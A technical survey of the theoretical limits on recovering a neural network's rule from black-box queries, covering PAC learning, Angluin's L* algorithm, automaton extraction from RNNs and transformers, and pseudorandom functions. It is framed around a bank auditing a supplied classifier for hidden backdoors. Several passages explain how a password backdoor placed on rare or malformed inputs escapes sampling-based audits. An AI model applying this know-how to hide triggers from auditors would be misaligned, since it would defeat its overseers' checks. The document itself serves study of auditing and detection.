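# Cryptographic and computational limits on recovering programs from black-box queries to neural networks

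## What it means to recover a program from queries

Black-box access to a neural network lets an observer choose inputs and see the outputs, but not the code or the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the network behaves. A bank has this kind of access if an outside company trains a loan classifier for it and runs the classifier as an online service. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) discusses such a bank, whose classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan amount, and answers yes or no. The bank can easily check accuracy by running the classifier on applications it has held back from the supplier. But it would also like to know what rule the classifier follows, including on unusual applications that almost never appear in a sample of ordinary customers, where a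 dishonest supplier could have hidden a backdoor.

Computational learning theory and cryptography both study how much of the rule the bank can work out. Learning theory grew out of Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Rivest's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* calls the two "sister fields" because a code-breaker usually knows the general design of a cipher and lacks only the key. Like the bank, the code-breaker is therefore trying to identify one unknown function within a known family by watching its inputs and outputs.

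Let an application be a string $x$ of $n$ bits, and let $f(x)=1$ mean approval. The observer does not know $f$ but knows a concept class that contains it, such as all decision trees with at most $s$ leaves or all networks of a given architecture. An observer is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in $n$, in the size $s$ of the unknown program and in $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error.

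### What the observer may ask

In the weakest form of access, the learner receives random examples, which are pairs $(x, f(x))$ with $x$ drawn from a distribution $D$. The learner does not control $D$ and, in the standard model, does not know it. A file of last year's applications with the classifier's decisions would give this kind of access.

In a membership query, the learner picks $x$ and receives $f(x)$. The name comes from thinking of $f$ as the set of strings it accepts, so the learner finds out whether $x$ is in that set. If the classifier returns a real number, such as an estimated probability of default, the query is called a value query, and a single answer can contain far more than one bit.

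Choosing the inputs can make recovery much faster. Suppose an application has 1,000 yes-or-no fields and the classifier uses only three of them. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, reports that for random examples from an arbitrary distribution, no known method is faster than brute force, which here means checking about 166 million triples of fields. With membership queries, the bank can take one approved and one rejected application, change half of the fields in which they differ, and query the result. Whatever the answer, the bank now has an approved and a rejected application that differ in half as many fields. After about ten repetitions, the two applications differ in a single field, which must be one the classifier uses.

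An equivalence query is much stronger. The learner submits a whole program $h$ and hears whether $h$ agrees with $f$ on every input; if it does not, the learner also receives a counterexample, an input on which the two differ. No ordinary customer service answers such questions. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, showed that random examples can stand in for them, at a price. The learner draws $q$ examples and compares $h$ with $f$ on each, and any disagreement serves as the counterexample. If $h$ is wrong with probability more than $\varepsilon$ under $D$, it survives all $q$ comparisons with probability at most

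$$(1-\varepsilon)^q \le e^{-\varepsilon q}.$$

Let $\delta$ be the risk of overall failure that the learner will accept. In place of the $i$-th equivalence query, the learner can draw $q_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)$ examples. The chance of wrongly passing a bad $h$ at that step is then at most $\delta/2^i$, and these chances sum to at most $\delta$ however many steps there are. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 1%, replacing the first equivalence query takes 530 examples. However, $h$ may now be wrong on inputs that $D$ rarely produces.

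### What counts as recovery

The most demanding goal is exact identification, in which the learner must output a program that agrees with $f$ on all $2^n$ inputs. Approximation under a stated distribution asks for less. The learner must output, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a program $h$ with

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[h(x)\neq f(x)]\le\varepsilon.$$

This is the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) criterion, which Valiant introduced. It allows mistakes on rare inputs, which for some classes greatly reduces the amount of data a learner needs. Angluin considers the functions that accept a single $n$-bit string and reject everything else. Identifying such a function exactly can take $2^n-1$ queries, even if the learner can use both membership and equivalence queries. To approximate it, a number of random examples linear in $n$ is enough, because a learner that never sees the accepted string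 can guess wrongly about it and still have a tiny error.

The least demanding goal is to predict one fresh output. In Angluin and Kharitonov's definition, from *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, the algorithm first makes as many membership queries and draws as many random examples as its running time allows. It then requests one challenge input $x$, drawn from $D$, and must guess $f(x)$ without further queries or examples. If it could still make queries after seeing $x$, it could simply query $f(x)$. It succeeds if its guess is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. They note that fixing $\varepsilon$ at 1/4 loses no generality, because Robert Schapire had shown how to turn a learner that does modestly better than guessing into an accurate one, and his argument still works with membership queries.

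A predictor does not have to explain the rule, so a proof that prediction is hard is the strongest negative result available. Anyone who has recovered a program can predict by running it on the challenge, and if the program meets the PAC criterion, the guess is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon+\delta$. So if no efficient algorithm can predict, none can identify the function exactly or approximate it either, provided the recovered program must itself run in reasonable time. The converse is false. Angluin's single-string functions are infeasible to identify exactly but easy to predict under, say, the uniform distribution, where "reject" is almost always right.

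Hardness of prediction also disposes of a loophole about the form of the answer. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, separate results that hold only when the learner must write its answer in a particular notation from representation-independent hardness, which holds whatever form the answer takes so long as a computer can evaluate it efficiently. Their example of the loophole is a rule made of two alternatives, each a conjunction of conditions:

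$$(a \wedge b)\vee(c\wedge d).$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". Learning such rules from random examples is NP-hard if the learner must answer in the same two-alternative form, which means that an efficient method would also solve a long list of problems that researchers believe to be intractable. Yet the same rule is equal to

$$(a\vee c)\wedge(a\vee d)\wedge(b\vee c)\wedge(b\vee d),$$

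and a learner that may answer in this second form, as Rivest explains, can do the job efficiently. A bank that insists on a rule its loan officers can read might therefore face an intractable problem where a bank content with a working copy would not.

### Too many questions, or too much computation

Some functions cannot be recovered because no feasible number of queries provides enough information. Suppose someone picks $f$ from all Boolean functions on $n$ bits by tossing a fair coin for each of its $2^n$ values. A learner that has made $q$ queries knows $q$ of the tosses and nothing about the others. With 60-bit inputs, a billion queries cover roughly one input in a billion, and any guess about the rest is right half the time. Unlimited computing power would not help, and the argument does not assume that any problem is computationally hard. The one-time pad, which Kearns and Valiant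 describe, protects messages in the same way. Two people share a long table of random bits and use each bit once to mask one bit of a message, so an eavesdropper without the table learns nothing, however long she computes.

It is quite different when the function has a short description. Suppose the observer knows the complete design of a program except for a 128-bit key $k$. There are $2^{128}$ candidate functions $f_k$. Call a candidate bad if its error under $D$ is more than $\varepsilon$. One bad candidate agrees with $m$ random examples with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$, so the chance that any bad candidate survives is at most $2^{128}e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives a bound that Servedio states for every finite class:

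$$m=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln 2^{128}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

The first logarithm is only about 89. With $\varepsilon=1/4$ and $\delta=1/100$, the formula gives 374 examples. If different keys give functions that disagree on about half of all inputs, as one would want in a cipher, every candidate except the true one is bad in this sense, so the examples identify the key. Fewer examples are usually enough, because each query at a random input then eliminates about half of the remaining wrong keys. After 200 queries, the expected number of wrong keys left is around $2^{-72}$.

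So a few hundred answers normally contain all the information about the program, but extracting it is hard. The obvious method is to try each of the roughly $3.4\times10^{38}$ keys against the recorded answers. A machine that tested a billion billion keys every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. For a well-designed keyed function, no known method improves on this enough to matter.

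The counting argument applies to any program of bounded length, cryptographic or not. Servedio concludes that a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, if the learner may take exponential time. A yes-or-no network with a billion 16-bit weights computes one of at most $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ functions, so by the same formula about 1.1 trillion random examples would be enough to learn it to within one per cent error. That is a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The obstacle is finding a set of weights that fits the examples.

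### Results that rest on an assumption

The proofs of computational hardness rely on the assumption that the search through keys must be slow, which nobody has proved. Servedio explains why a proof would be hard to find. Checking whether a given program fits a set of examples is easy. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, then an efficient algorithm could find a program that fits, and the counting bound would guarantee that the program is approximately right. An unconditional proof that polynomial-size circuits are hard to learn would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP.

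Proofs of representation-independent hardness assume more than P ≠ NP. They need problems that are hard on average, because secret keys are chosen at random and a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy on typical instances. Candidates include factoring the product of two large random primes. An efficient algorithm for one of these problems would invalidate the learning results that assume it is hard, but would not affect the query-counting arguments.

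Even if the assumption is true, a hardness theorem of this kind only rules out an efficient algorithm that succeeds across a whole class, or for a randomly chosen member of it. The bank's own classifier may well be one of the members that are easy to recover.

### What cryptography promises

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. Given $g(x)$ for a random $x$, any efficient algorithm has only a negligible probability of finding some $x'$ with $g(x')=g(x)$, meaning that the probability eventually falls below $1/p(n)$ for every polynomial $p$. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate. Most of the cryptographic tools in this subject require only that a one-way function exists.

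A pseudorandom function uses a short key to define what looks like an enormous table of random bits. Rivest lists its properties: a $k$-bit key names each function in the family, anyone who has the key can evaluate the function efficiently, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish a random member of the family from a truly random function. The last property holds even if the algorithm chooses each query based on earlier answers. The 128-bit program above was an informal version of a pseudorandom function. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom functions.

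In a digital signature scheme, the holder of a secret key can sign any message, producing a string that anyone with the public key can check. Under the security definition that Goldwasser and colleagues use, an efficient forger who has the public key and has obtained signatures on as many messages as it likes still cannot produce a new valid message-signature pair, except with negligible probability. One-way functions are enough to build such schemes too. The checking program accepts a great many inputs, but even if its code is public, no efficient observer can find one of them without the secret key.

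### From circuits to networks

Most of the theorems in this area concern Boolean circuits, which combine bits through AND, OR and NOT gates. They are relevant to neural networks because a network can compute any function a circuit can. The simplest artificial unit, the threshold unit, takes inputs $x$, weights $w$ and a threshold $b$, and outputs 1 if $w\cdot x\ge b$ and 0 otherwise. It computes AND with weights $(1,1)$ and threshold 2, OR with the same weights and threshold 1, and NOT with a single input, weight $-1$ and threshold 0. Goldwasser and colleagues use units like these to show that for any Boolean circuit of constant fan-in (a fixed limit on how many inputs each gate has), a network of threshold units with the same depth computes the same function.

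Many modern networks instead use ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and a weighted sum. These can also compute logic gates on bits, since $\max(0,\,x+y-1)$ is AND, $\max(0,\,1-x)$ is NOT, and combining the two gives OR.

An efficient method for recovering every network of a given size and depth from its answers on bit strings would therefore also recover every circuit that fits inside such a network. If those circuits are hard to predict, the networks are too. The argument concerns networks that some choice of weights can produce, but ordinary training may never arrive at such weights. It also assumes that the observer queries only bit strings. Real networks usually accept fractional inputs as well, and a unit that imitates an AND gate perfectly on zeros and ones may reveal a good deal when the input is 0.7.

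## Finite automata and the cost of a hidden password

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is about the simplest program that can read input of any length. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and its only memory is its current state. It has a finite alphabet $\Sigma$, a finite set $Q$ of states, a start state $q_0$, a transition function $\tau: Q\times\Sigma\to Q$, and a set $F\subseteq Q$ of accepting states. It starts in $q_0$, moves from $q$ to $\tau(q,a)$ on reading $a$, and accepts the string if it finishes in $F$. Its language is the set of strings it accepts, and its size is the number of its states.

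An observer with black-box access cannot see the states but can sometimes tell them apart. If $f(uz)\neq f(vz)$ for some continuation $z$, the strings $u$ and $v$ must have led to different states, because the same continuation from the same state always gives the same answer. Call $u$ and $v$ equivalent if no continuation separates them. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, some DFA recognises a language if and only if this relation has finitely many classes, and the smallest such DFA is unique and has one state for each class (Marzouk, 2020, *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*).

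### The password automaton

An automaton that accepts only a single $n$-bit string $p$, the password, needs $n+2$ states. It uses $n+1$ of them to track how many symbols of $p$ it has matched so far, from 0 to $n$. The other is a dead state that it enters on any mistake and never leaves.

Angluin uses an adversary to prove how many membership queries it takes to identify $p$. The adversary keeps a list of all $2^n$ candidates instead of choosing $p$ in advance. It answers "no" to every query and removes the queried string from the list if it has length $n$, so each query removes at most one candidate. While at least two candidates remain, they all fit every answer, and a learner that stops and names one of them may be wrong. A learner that must always be right therefore needs $2^n-1$ queries in the worst case.

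For $n=40$, the automaton has 42 states and its transition table has 84 entries. A learner that makes 1,000 queries a second needs about 35 years to make all $2^{40}-1\approx 1.1\times10^{12}$ queries. If the owner picked the password at random, the learner finds it after about 17 years on average.

This bound needs no cryptography. It would hold even if P = NP, and a faster computer is no use to the learner unless it can also make queries faster. A few hundred answers were enough to determine a 128-bit key, but here each "no" rules out only one candidate. White-box access, on the other hand, makes the problem trivial, since anyone who has the transition table can follow the 40 transitions from the start state to the accepting state and read off $p$. (Digital signatures can guard an input in a way that survives publication of the code, which matters for backdoors.)

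An equivalence query also makes the problem trivial. If the learner proposes the one-state automaton that rejects everything, the proposal is wrong on exactly one string, so the counterexample has to be the password. Angluin's $2^n-1$ bound for membership and equivalence queries together applied to a learner that could propose only single-string functions. She also shows that the bound holds for learners that may propose any automaton with $n+2$ states if the reply to an equivalence query is only yes or no, so all the help comes from the counterexample.

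### Angluin's L* algorithm

Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, gave an algorithm, L*, that identifies any DFA exactly using both membership and equivalence queries. The learner needs to know the alphabet but not the number of states.

The learner keeps an observation table built from a set $S$ of prefixes and a set $E$ of suffixes, both initially containing only the empty string $\epsilon$. The table has a row for each $s$ in $S$ and for each one-symbol extension $sa$, and a column for each $e$ in $E$. The entry in row $u$ and column $e$ is $f(ue)$, which takes one membership query to fill. Strings with different rows must lead to different states, but strings with the same row may also lead to different states if the table still lacks a suffix that separates them.

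Before making a proposal, the learner checks the table for two properties:

- The table is closed if the row of every extension $sa$ equals the row of some string in $S$. If it is not, $sa$ leads to a state that no string in $S$ reaches, and the learner moves $sa$ into $S$.
- The table is consistent if, whenever $s_1$ and $s_2$ in $S$ have the same row, $s_1a$ and $s_2a$ also have the same row for every symbol $a$. If they differ in some column $e$, then the suffix $ae$ separates $s_1$ from $s_2$, and the learner adds $ae$ to $E$.

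Once the table is closed and consistent, the learner can read an automaton off it. Each distinct row of a string in $S$ becomes a state. The row of $\epsilon$ is the start state, a state is accepting if its entry in column $\epsilon$ is 1, and on symbol $a$ the automaton moves from the row of $s$ to the row of $sa$. Closedness guarantees that the row of $sa$ is one of the states, and consistency guarantees that it is the same for every $s$ in $S$ with the same row. The learner submits this automaton as an equivalence query. If the answer is a counterexample $w$, the learner adds $w$ and all its prefixes to $S$, makes the table closed and consistent again, and submits a new automaton.

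Suppose the unknown language is the set of strings of 0s and 1s in which the number of 1s is divisible by three. The smallest automaton for it has three states, one for each remainder. The learner first queries $\epsilon$ (yes), 0 (yes) and 1 (no). No string in $S$ has the row of 1, so the table is not closed. The learner moves 1 into $S$ and queries 10 and 11 (both no). The table is now closed and consistent. It yields a two-state conjecture that accepts exactly the strings with no 1s, and the shortest counterexample is 111.

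The learner adds 11 and 111 to $S$ and fills in the new rows. Now 1 and 11 have the same row, a single 0, but appending a 1 gives 11, which the unknown automaton rejects, and 111, which it accepts. The table is inconsistent, so the learner adds the suffix 1 to $E$. After five more membership queries the table looks like this:

| String | Column $\epsilon$ | Column 1 | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ | 1 | 0 | in $S$ |
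| 1 | 0 | 0 | in $S$ |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | in $S$ |
| 111 | 1 | 0 | in $S$ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | extension |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | extension |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | extension |
| 1110 | 1 | 0 | extension |
| 1111 | 0 | 0 | extension |

The table has three distinct rows and describes the correct automaton. The whole run took 14 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

The learner always finishes quickly because its table can never have more than $m$ distinct rows, where $m$ is the number of states of the smallest automaton. Strings that lead to the same state of that automaton get the same answer for every suffix, so their rows are identical. Repairing a failure of closedness or consistency adds a distinct row to $S$, and so does processing a counterexample $w$. If adding the prefixes of $w$ produced no new row, even after repairs, the learner would arrive at the same conjecture as before. But a conjecture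 drawn from a closed and consistent table agrees with every entry, and the table now contains the correct answer for $w$, which the old conjecture got wrong. Hence the learner makes at most $m$ equivalence queries.

The number of membership queries depends on how the learner handles counterexamples. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* use a leaner version than Angluin's original. Let $w=w_1\dots w_\ell$ be a counterexample, and let $q_i$ be the string in $S$ that stands for the conjecture's state after $i$ symbols. The learner queries $q_i$ followed by the rest of $w$. At $i=0$ this is $w$ itself, so the answer is $f(w)$. At $i=\ell$ the answer is the conjecture's own verdict on $w$, which is wrong. Somewhere in between the answer must flip, and binary search finds such a place with about $\log_2\ell$ queries. There, the strings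 $q_{i-1}w_i$ and $q_i$ have identical rows, but the remaining suffix $w_{i+1}\dots w_\ell$ separates them. The learner adds that suffix as a column and $q_{i-1}w_i$ as a new member of $S$. With counterexamples of length at most $\ell$, the total is at most

$$m^2(1+|\Sigma|)+m\log_2\ell$$

membership queries.

For the 40-bit password automaton, $m=42$ and $|\Sigma|=2$. If no counterexample is longer than 64 symbols, the bound is 5,544 membership queries. At 1,000 queries a second, that takes less than six seconds, compared with 35 years without equivalence queries. No polynomial-time algorithm can identify every DFA from equivalence queries alone.

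The bound depends on the number of states in the smallest deterministic automaton, even though a nondeterministic automaton or a union of several automata can describe the same language with exponentially fewer states. The bound also grows with the length of the counterexamples, but if the teacher always returns a shortest one, the number of queries is polynomial in $m$ alone. *Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time* (2025) extends this kind of learning to automata with a counter, and its learner relies on always getting a shortest counterexample.

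### Random samples in place of equivalence queries

Angluin showed that random examples can replace equivalence queries, so a bank without a teacher can draw strings from a distribution $D$ of its choice and query the supplier's classifier on each one. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$, the 42 rounds that a 42-state automaton might take would need only about 82,000 examples.

When this version runs on the 40-bit password automaton, with $D$ uniform over 40-bit strings, its initial queries to the classifier, starting with the empty string, all return "no". Its first conjecture is therefore the automaton that rejects everything. The learner tests this conjecture on 530 random strings, which have about a one in two billion chance of including the password. It therefore almost certainly stops after half a second, with an automaton that has one state instead of 42. This automaton easily meets the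 PAC criterion, since its error under $D$ is $2^{-40}$, about ten billion times smaller than the allowed error, but it doesn't reveal whether there is a password.

Asking for more accuracy does not help. To be 99% sure of catching an error as rare as $2^{-40}$, the learner would need about 5.8 trillion examples in the first round, which is more than it would need to try every password. A better choice of $D$ can help. If one in every hundred strings in the bank's actual traffic contained the password, the chance that 530 examples from that traffic would all miss it is about 0.5%. But somebody who hides a password will naturally choose one that ordinary traffic does not contain.

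### Automata extracted from recurrent networks

The system that answers L*'s membership queries does not have to be an automaton. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applied L* to recurrent neural networks (RNNs). An RNN reads a sequence one symbol at a time, like an automaton, but its state is a vector of real numbers, and after the last symbol a classifier turns that vector into "accept" or "reject". The networks in the paper had between 50 and several hundred such numbers per layer. Membership queries were easy to answer by running the string through the network, but equivalence queries took much more work.

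Random sampling was one option, but Weiss and colleagues expected it to be slow when the conjecture was already close to the network. They looked at the state vectors instead. Their method divides the space of vectors into regions and treats each region as one state of a rough automaton. At first there is just one region. The method then explores the rough automaton and the L* conjecture in parallel, following the same symbols in both. Suppose two strings $w_1$ and $w_2$ end in the same region but in different states of the conjecture. The conjecture is minimal, so some suffix $s$ separates those two states, and the rough automaton and the conjecture must disagree on $w_1s$ or on $w_2s$. Running both strings through the network settles which is at fault. If it is the conjecture, L* gets a genuine counterexample. Otherwise the region was too coarse, and the method splits it in two with a classifier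 trained on the state vectors. (The first split is deliberately finer, to keep the search from stopping too early.)

This requires more than black-box access, since the observer must read the network's internal state after every symbol. It also does not answer the equivalence query with certainty because, as Weiss and colleagues point out, the rough automaton and the conjecture can agree with each other while the network differs from both.

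The method worked very well on small languages. It recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for each network trained on one of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of toy languages whose automata have at most five states. Nine other networks had learned random ten-state automata over three letters. Eight of the automata extracted from them had 10 or 11 states, and the ninth had 155. On average, the nine agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of test strings, even strings 1,000 letters long. In a larger set of 54 experiments, 36 recovered exactly the language on which Weiss and colleagues had trained the network. One produced a two-state automaton that fitted its network badly, because the approximate equivalence test had accepted it too soon.

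They also compared the method with random sampling on networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses. No DFA can do this for unlimited nesting, but each counterexample let L* learn one more level. In 400 seconds, the state-based search reached nesting depth 8 on both networks, while random sampling reached depth 2 on one and depth 3 on the other. As with the password, but to a lesser degree, random sampling struggles because a random string of letters and brackets almost never contains deeply nested, correctly matched brackets. The state-based search also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepted, although that network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

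The email experiment is the most relevant to auditing. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses until it scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, their method found that the network accepted several strings with no @ sign. Random sampling ran for 400 seconds and found no counterexample beyond the one they had supplied at the start. But their method did not describe this network accurately. After about three minutes it had a 134-state automaton that did little better than chance on the training strings, and then it ran out of time. L* keeps adding states when no small automaton matches the network's behaviour.

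Later work applied the approach to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer has no state vector that it updates symbol by symbol, so *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) uses the activations just before the output layer instead. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) likewise first models the transformer as an automaton with continuous states, then runs L* on that model. It describes the resulting transitions as more a simulation than an account of how the transformer works. Both methods need access to activations.

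*Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, a recent preprint by da Silva and Yovine (2026), returns to sampling with a method that needs only yes-or-no answers. The method encodes each string of a language with nested brackets as a tree, so that a version of L* for tree automata can learn the language. It replaces equivalence queries with tests on trees drawn uniformly at random, using Angluin's sample sizes. An earlier method for such languages worked only on recurrent networks, because it searched their internal states. It also assumed that the network rejects any string with mismatched brackets, so it never queried one.

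When da Silva and Yovine dropped that assumption on a transformer trained on balanced brackets, the learned tree automaton grew from 2 states to as many as 53. The two learners differ only in how they treat mismatched strings, so the transformer must have been accepting some of them. A learner that assumes the answer on malformed inputs will miss whatever the network does on them, and they are an obvious place to put a password. A single accepted malformed string proves the assumption false, but da Silva and Yovine note that failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it holds, because the malformed strings their detector happens to query are not a representative sample.

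### Deciding whether a network and an automaton agree

All of these methods approximate the equivalence query, which leaves open whether someone with the weights could answer it exactly. For two DFAs, this is easy to do by running both on the same inputs and exploring every pair of states they can reach together. If the automata have $m_1$ and $m_2$ states, there are at most $m_1m_2$ pairs. If one state in a reachable pair accepts and the other rejects, the input that leads to that pair is a counterexample. Otherwise, the automata are equivalent.

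No such method exists for recurrent networks in general. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove that no algorithm can decide, for every RNN language model built from ReLU units and every probabilistic automaton, whether the two assign the same weight to every string. Both models assign a weight to each string, and the automaton does so by choosing its transitions at random.

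The proof reduces the halting problem to this question. An older construction by Siegelmann and colleagues stores a stack of bits in a single hidden unit, as the base-4 digits of a fraction, and a machine with two stacks can simulate any Turing machine. So for any program $M$ and input $w$, there is a network that runs $M$ on $w$, one step per symbol, with a unit that stays at 0 until $M$ halts and then turns to 1. The network's only letter is $a$. While the halting unit is 0, the network gives equal probability to another $a$ and to the end of the string, so the string of $n$ letters has weight $1/2^{n+1}$. Once the unit turns to 1, these probabilities differ. A one-state automaton that stops with probability 1/2 at each step, including before the first letter, always gives the string of $n$ letters weight $1/2^{n+1}$. The network and the automaton are equivalent exactly when $M$ never halts,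 so an algorithm that decided equivalence would solve the halting problem.

Marzouk and de la Higuera list as an open question whether an algorithm can decide if an ordinary DFA accepts exactly the strings whose weight reaches some cut-off. Applying a cut-off is how one would turn such a network into a yes-or-no classifier. For general ReLU networks, the answer seems to be no. A theorem they take from earlier work shows that no algorithm can tell whether such a network gives any string a weight above a given cut-off, and comparing the network with a DFA that rejects every string amounts to asking the same thing. This is the password question again, and even complete knowledge of the network's parameters does not provide a general method for answering it.

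Undecidability depends on allowing strings of unlimited length and hidden units of unlimited precision. If the network and the automaton need only agree on strings up to a given length, the problem becomes decidable, because one can check every string. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that it is still EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either, and unlike most hardness results, this rests on no unproved assumption. The result requires the length limit to be written in binary, where a 40-digit limit allows strings of up to about a trillion symbols.

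They also prove a hardness result that holds with limited precision. If the network defines a proper probability distribution over strings, it is NP-hard to decide whether its probability for some string up to a given length differs by more than $c$ from the probability under a probabilistic automaton. The proof starts from a logical formula made of clauses and builds an automaton in which the probability of an $n$-bit string rises with the number of clauses it satisfies. The network gives equal probability to all strings of the same length, so the largest gap shows whether some string satisfies every clause. This network has only two hidden units and stores no information about its input, so two bits per number are enough and the argument carries over to other recurrent architectures. However, all of the difficulty comes from the automaton, which branches at random, so the theorem does not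 directly cover the deterministic automata that L* produces.

With a fixed number of bits per hidden unit, a recurrent network has finitely many possible states, so it is a finite automaton. Exploring pairs of states would then decide equivalence, and L* would identify the network exactly if it had a teacher. But both methods take time polynomial in the number of states, and a network with 100 hidden units of 16 bits each can have up to $2^{1600}$ states.

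## Pseudorandom functions and unlearnable circuits

Unlike the password automaton, which is hard to identify but easy to predict, a pseudorandom function is hard to predict even though a short program computes it. Alan Turing described a similar small program that he had set up on a computer in Manchester. It returned a number for any sixteen-figure number it was given, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the one for an untried input. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali quoted him at the start of *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986), which showed how to construct pseudorandom functions if one-way functions exist.

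### The definition

Let $F_k$ be the member of a pseudorandom function family that belongs to the $\lambda$-bit key $k$, with inputs of $n$ bits. To define exactly what it means to look random, Bogdanov and Rosen, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, use a distinguisher $D$. This is a circuit of size at most $t$ that queries an unknown function at inputs of its choice, each of which may depend on earlier answers, and then accepts or rejects. Write $D^f$ for $D$ when $f$ answers its queries. The family is $(t,\varepsilon)$-pseudorandom if every such $D$ satisfies

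$$\left|\Pr_k[D^{F_k}\text{ accepts}]-\Pr_R[D^R\text{ accepts}]\right|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $k$ is a random key and $R$ is a truly random function. In the asymptotic version, $\varepsilon$ must be negligible for every polynomial $t$.

The first probability is over the choice of key. No single fixed function could meet the definition, because a distinguisher could contain a copy of it and compare the answers.

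### The tree construction

The construction starts from a pseudorandom generator $G$, which stretches a random $\lambda$-bit seed $s$ into $2\lambda$ bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from truly random ones. Any one-way function is enough to build such a generator. Let $G_0(s)$ and $G_1(s)$ be the first and second halves of $G(s)$.

Now imagine a binary tree of depth $n$ with a string of $\lambda$ bits at each node. The string at the root is the key $k$. If a node holds $s$, its left child holds $G_0(s)$ and its right child holds $G_1(s)$. To evaluate the function at $x$, start at the root, go left for each 0 in $x$ and right for each 1, and output the string at the leaf:

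$$F_k(x_1\dots x_n)=G_{x_n}(\cdots G_{x_2}(G_{x_1}(k))\cdots).$$

On input 010, for example, the output is $G_0(G_1(G_0(k)))$. Keeping only the first bit of the leaf gives a yes-or-no function. With 128-bit inputs, the tree has $2^{128}$ leaves, far too many to store, but anyone with the key can compute any leaf by applying $G$ 128 times.

The proof that $F_k$ is pseudorandom replaces the levels of the tree with random strings, one level at a time. For each $i$ from 0 to $n$, let $H_i$ be the function obtained by putting independent random strings at all nodes of level $i$ and using $G$ to fill in the levels below. Then $H_0$ is $F_k$ with a random key, and $H_n$ is a truly random function because all its leaves are random.

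Suppose a distinguisher $D$ makes at most $q$ queries and accepts $H_0$ and $H_n$ with probabilities that differ by $\delta$. There are $n$ steps from $H_0$ to $H_n$, so for some $i$ the probabilities for $H_i$ and $H_{i+1}$ differ by at least $\delta/n$. An attacker can then use $D$ to break $G$. It receives $q$ strings of $2\lambda$ bits, either all outputs of $G$ on random seeds or all truly random. It runs $D$ and builds only the parts of the tree needed to answer $D$'s queries. Whenever a query passes through a new node at level $i$, the attacker places the two halves of the next string at that node's children and uses $G$ below them. The answers follow $H_i$ if the strings came from $G$ and $H_{i+1}$ if they are random, so $D$'s output distinguishes the two cases with advantage at least $\delta/n$.

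Replacing the $q$ strings one by one costs another factor of $q$. If no attacker of suitable size can distinguish a single output of $G$ from a random string with advantage more than $\varepsilon_G$, then

$$\delta\le n\,q\,\varepsilon_G.$$

For 128-bit inputs and $2^{40}$ queries, $nq=2^{47}$. If $\varepsilon_G=2^{-100}$, the distinguisher's advantage is at most $2^{-53}$. (The attacker has to be somewhat larger than $D$, since it must keep track of the nodes $D$ has visited.)

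### Turning a learner into a distinguisher

Angluin and Kharitonov credit Valiant with the observation that pseudorandom functions make general Boolean circuits unpredictable, even with membership queries. Suppose a learner $A$ makes at most $q$ queries, receives a uniformly random challenge $x$, and then guesses the function's value at $x$ correctly with probability $1/2+\gamma$ for every polynomial-size circuit. A distinguisher can use it as follows:

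1. Run $A$ and answer its queries by querying the unknown function.
2. Choose a random $x$ and give it to $A$ as the challenge.
3. Query the unknown function at $x$, and accept if $A$ guessed correctly.

If the unknown function is $F_k$, the distinguisher accepts with probability at least $1/2+\gamma$, because a polynomial-size circuit computes $F_k$. If it is a truly random function $R$, then $R(x)$ is a coin toss that is independent of everything $A$ has seen, unless $A$ has already queried $x$. That happens with probability at most $q/2^n$. The distinguisher therefore accepts $R$ with probability at most $1/2+q/2^n$, and its advantage is at least

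$$\gamma-\frac{q}{2^n}.$$

Pseudorandomness limits this advantage to $\varepsilon$, so $\gamma\le\varepsilon+q/2^n$. If one-way functions exist, both terms are negligible for every efficient learner, so none can do noticeably better than guessing.

With 128-bit inputs and $2^{40}$ queries, the chance that the learner has already queried the challenge is at most $2^{40}/2^{128}=2^{-88}$, or about three in $10^{27}$. That many queries would be enough to find any 40-bit password, but against a pseudorandom function with $\varepsilon=2^{-53}$, the learner would do better than a coin toss by little more than one part in $10^{16}$.

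A small change to the distinguisher shows that the learner cannot do well on any reasonable share of keys either. After $A$ has finished its queries, the distinguisher tests it on 1,000 random challenges instead of one, and accepts if it gets more than 62.5% right. Against a truly random function, each answer is a coin toss, so this happens less than once in a trillion attempts. If $A$ reached 75% accuracy on even one key in a million, the distinguisher would therefore accept $F_k$ noticeably more often than $R$.

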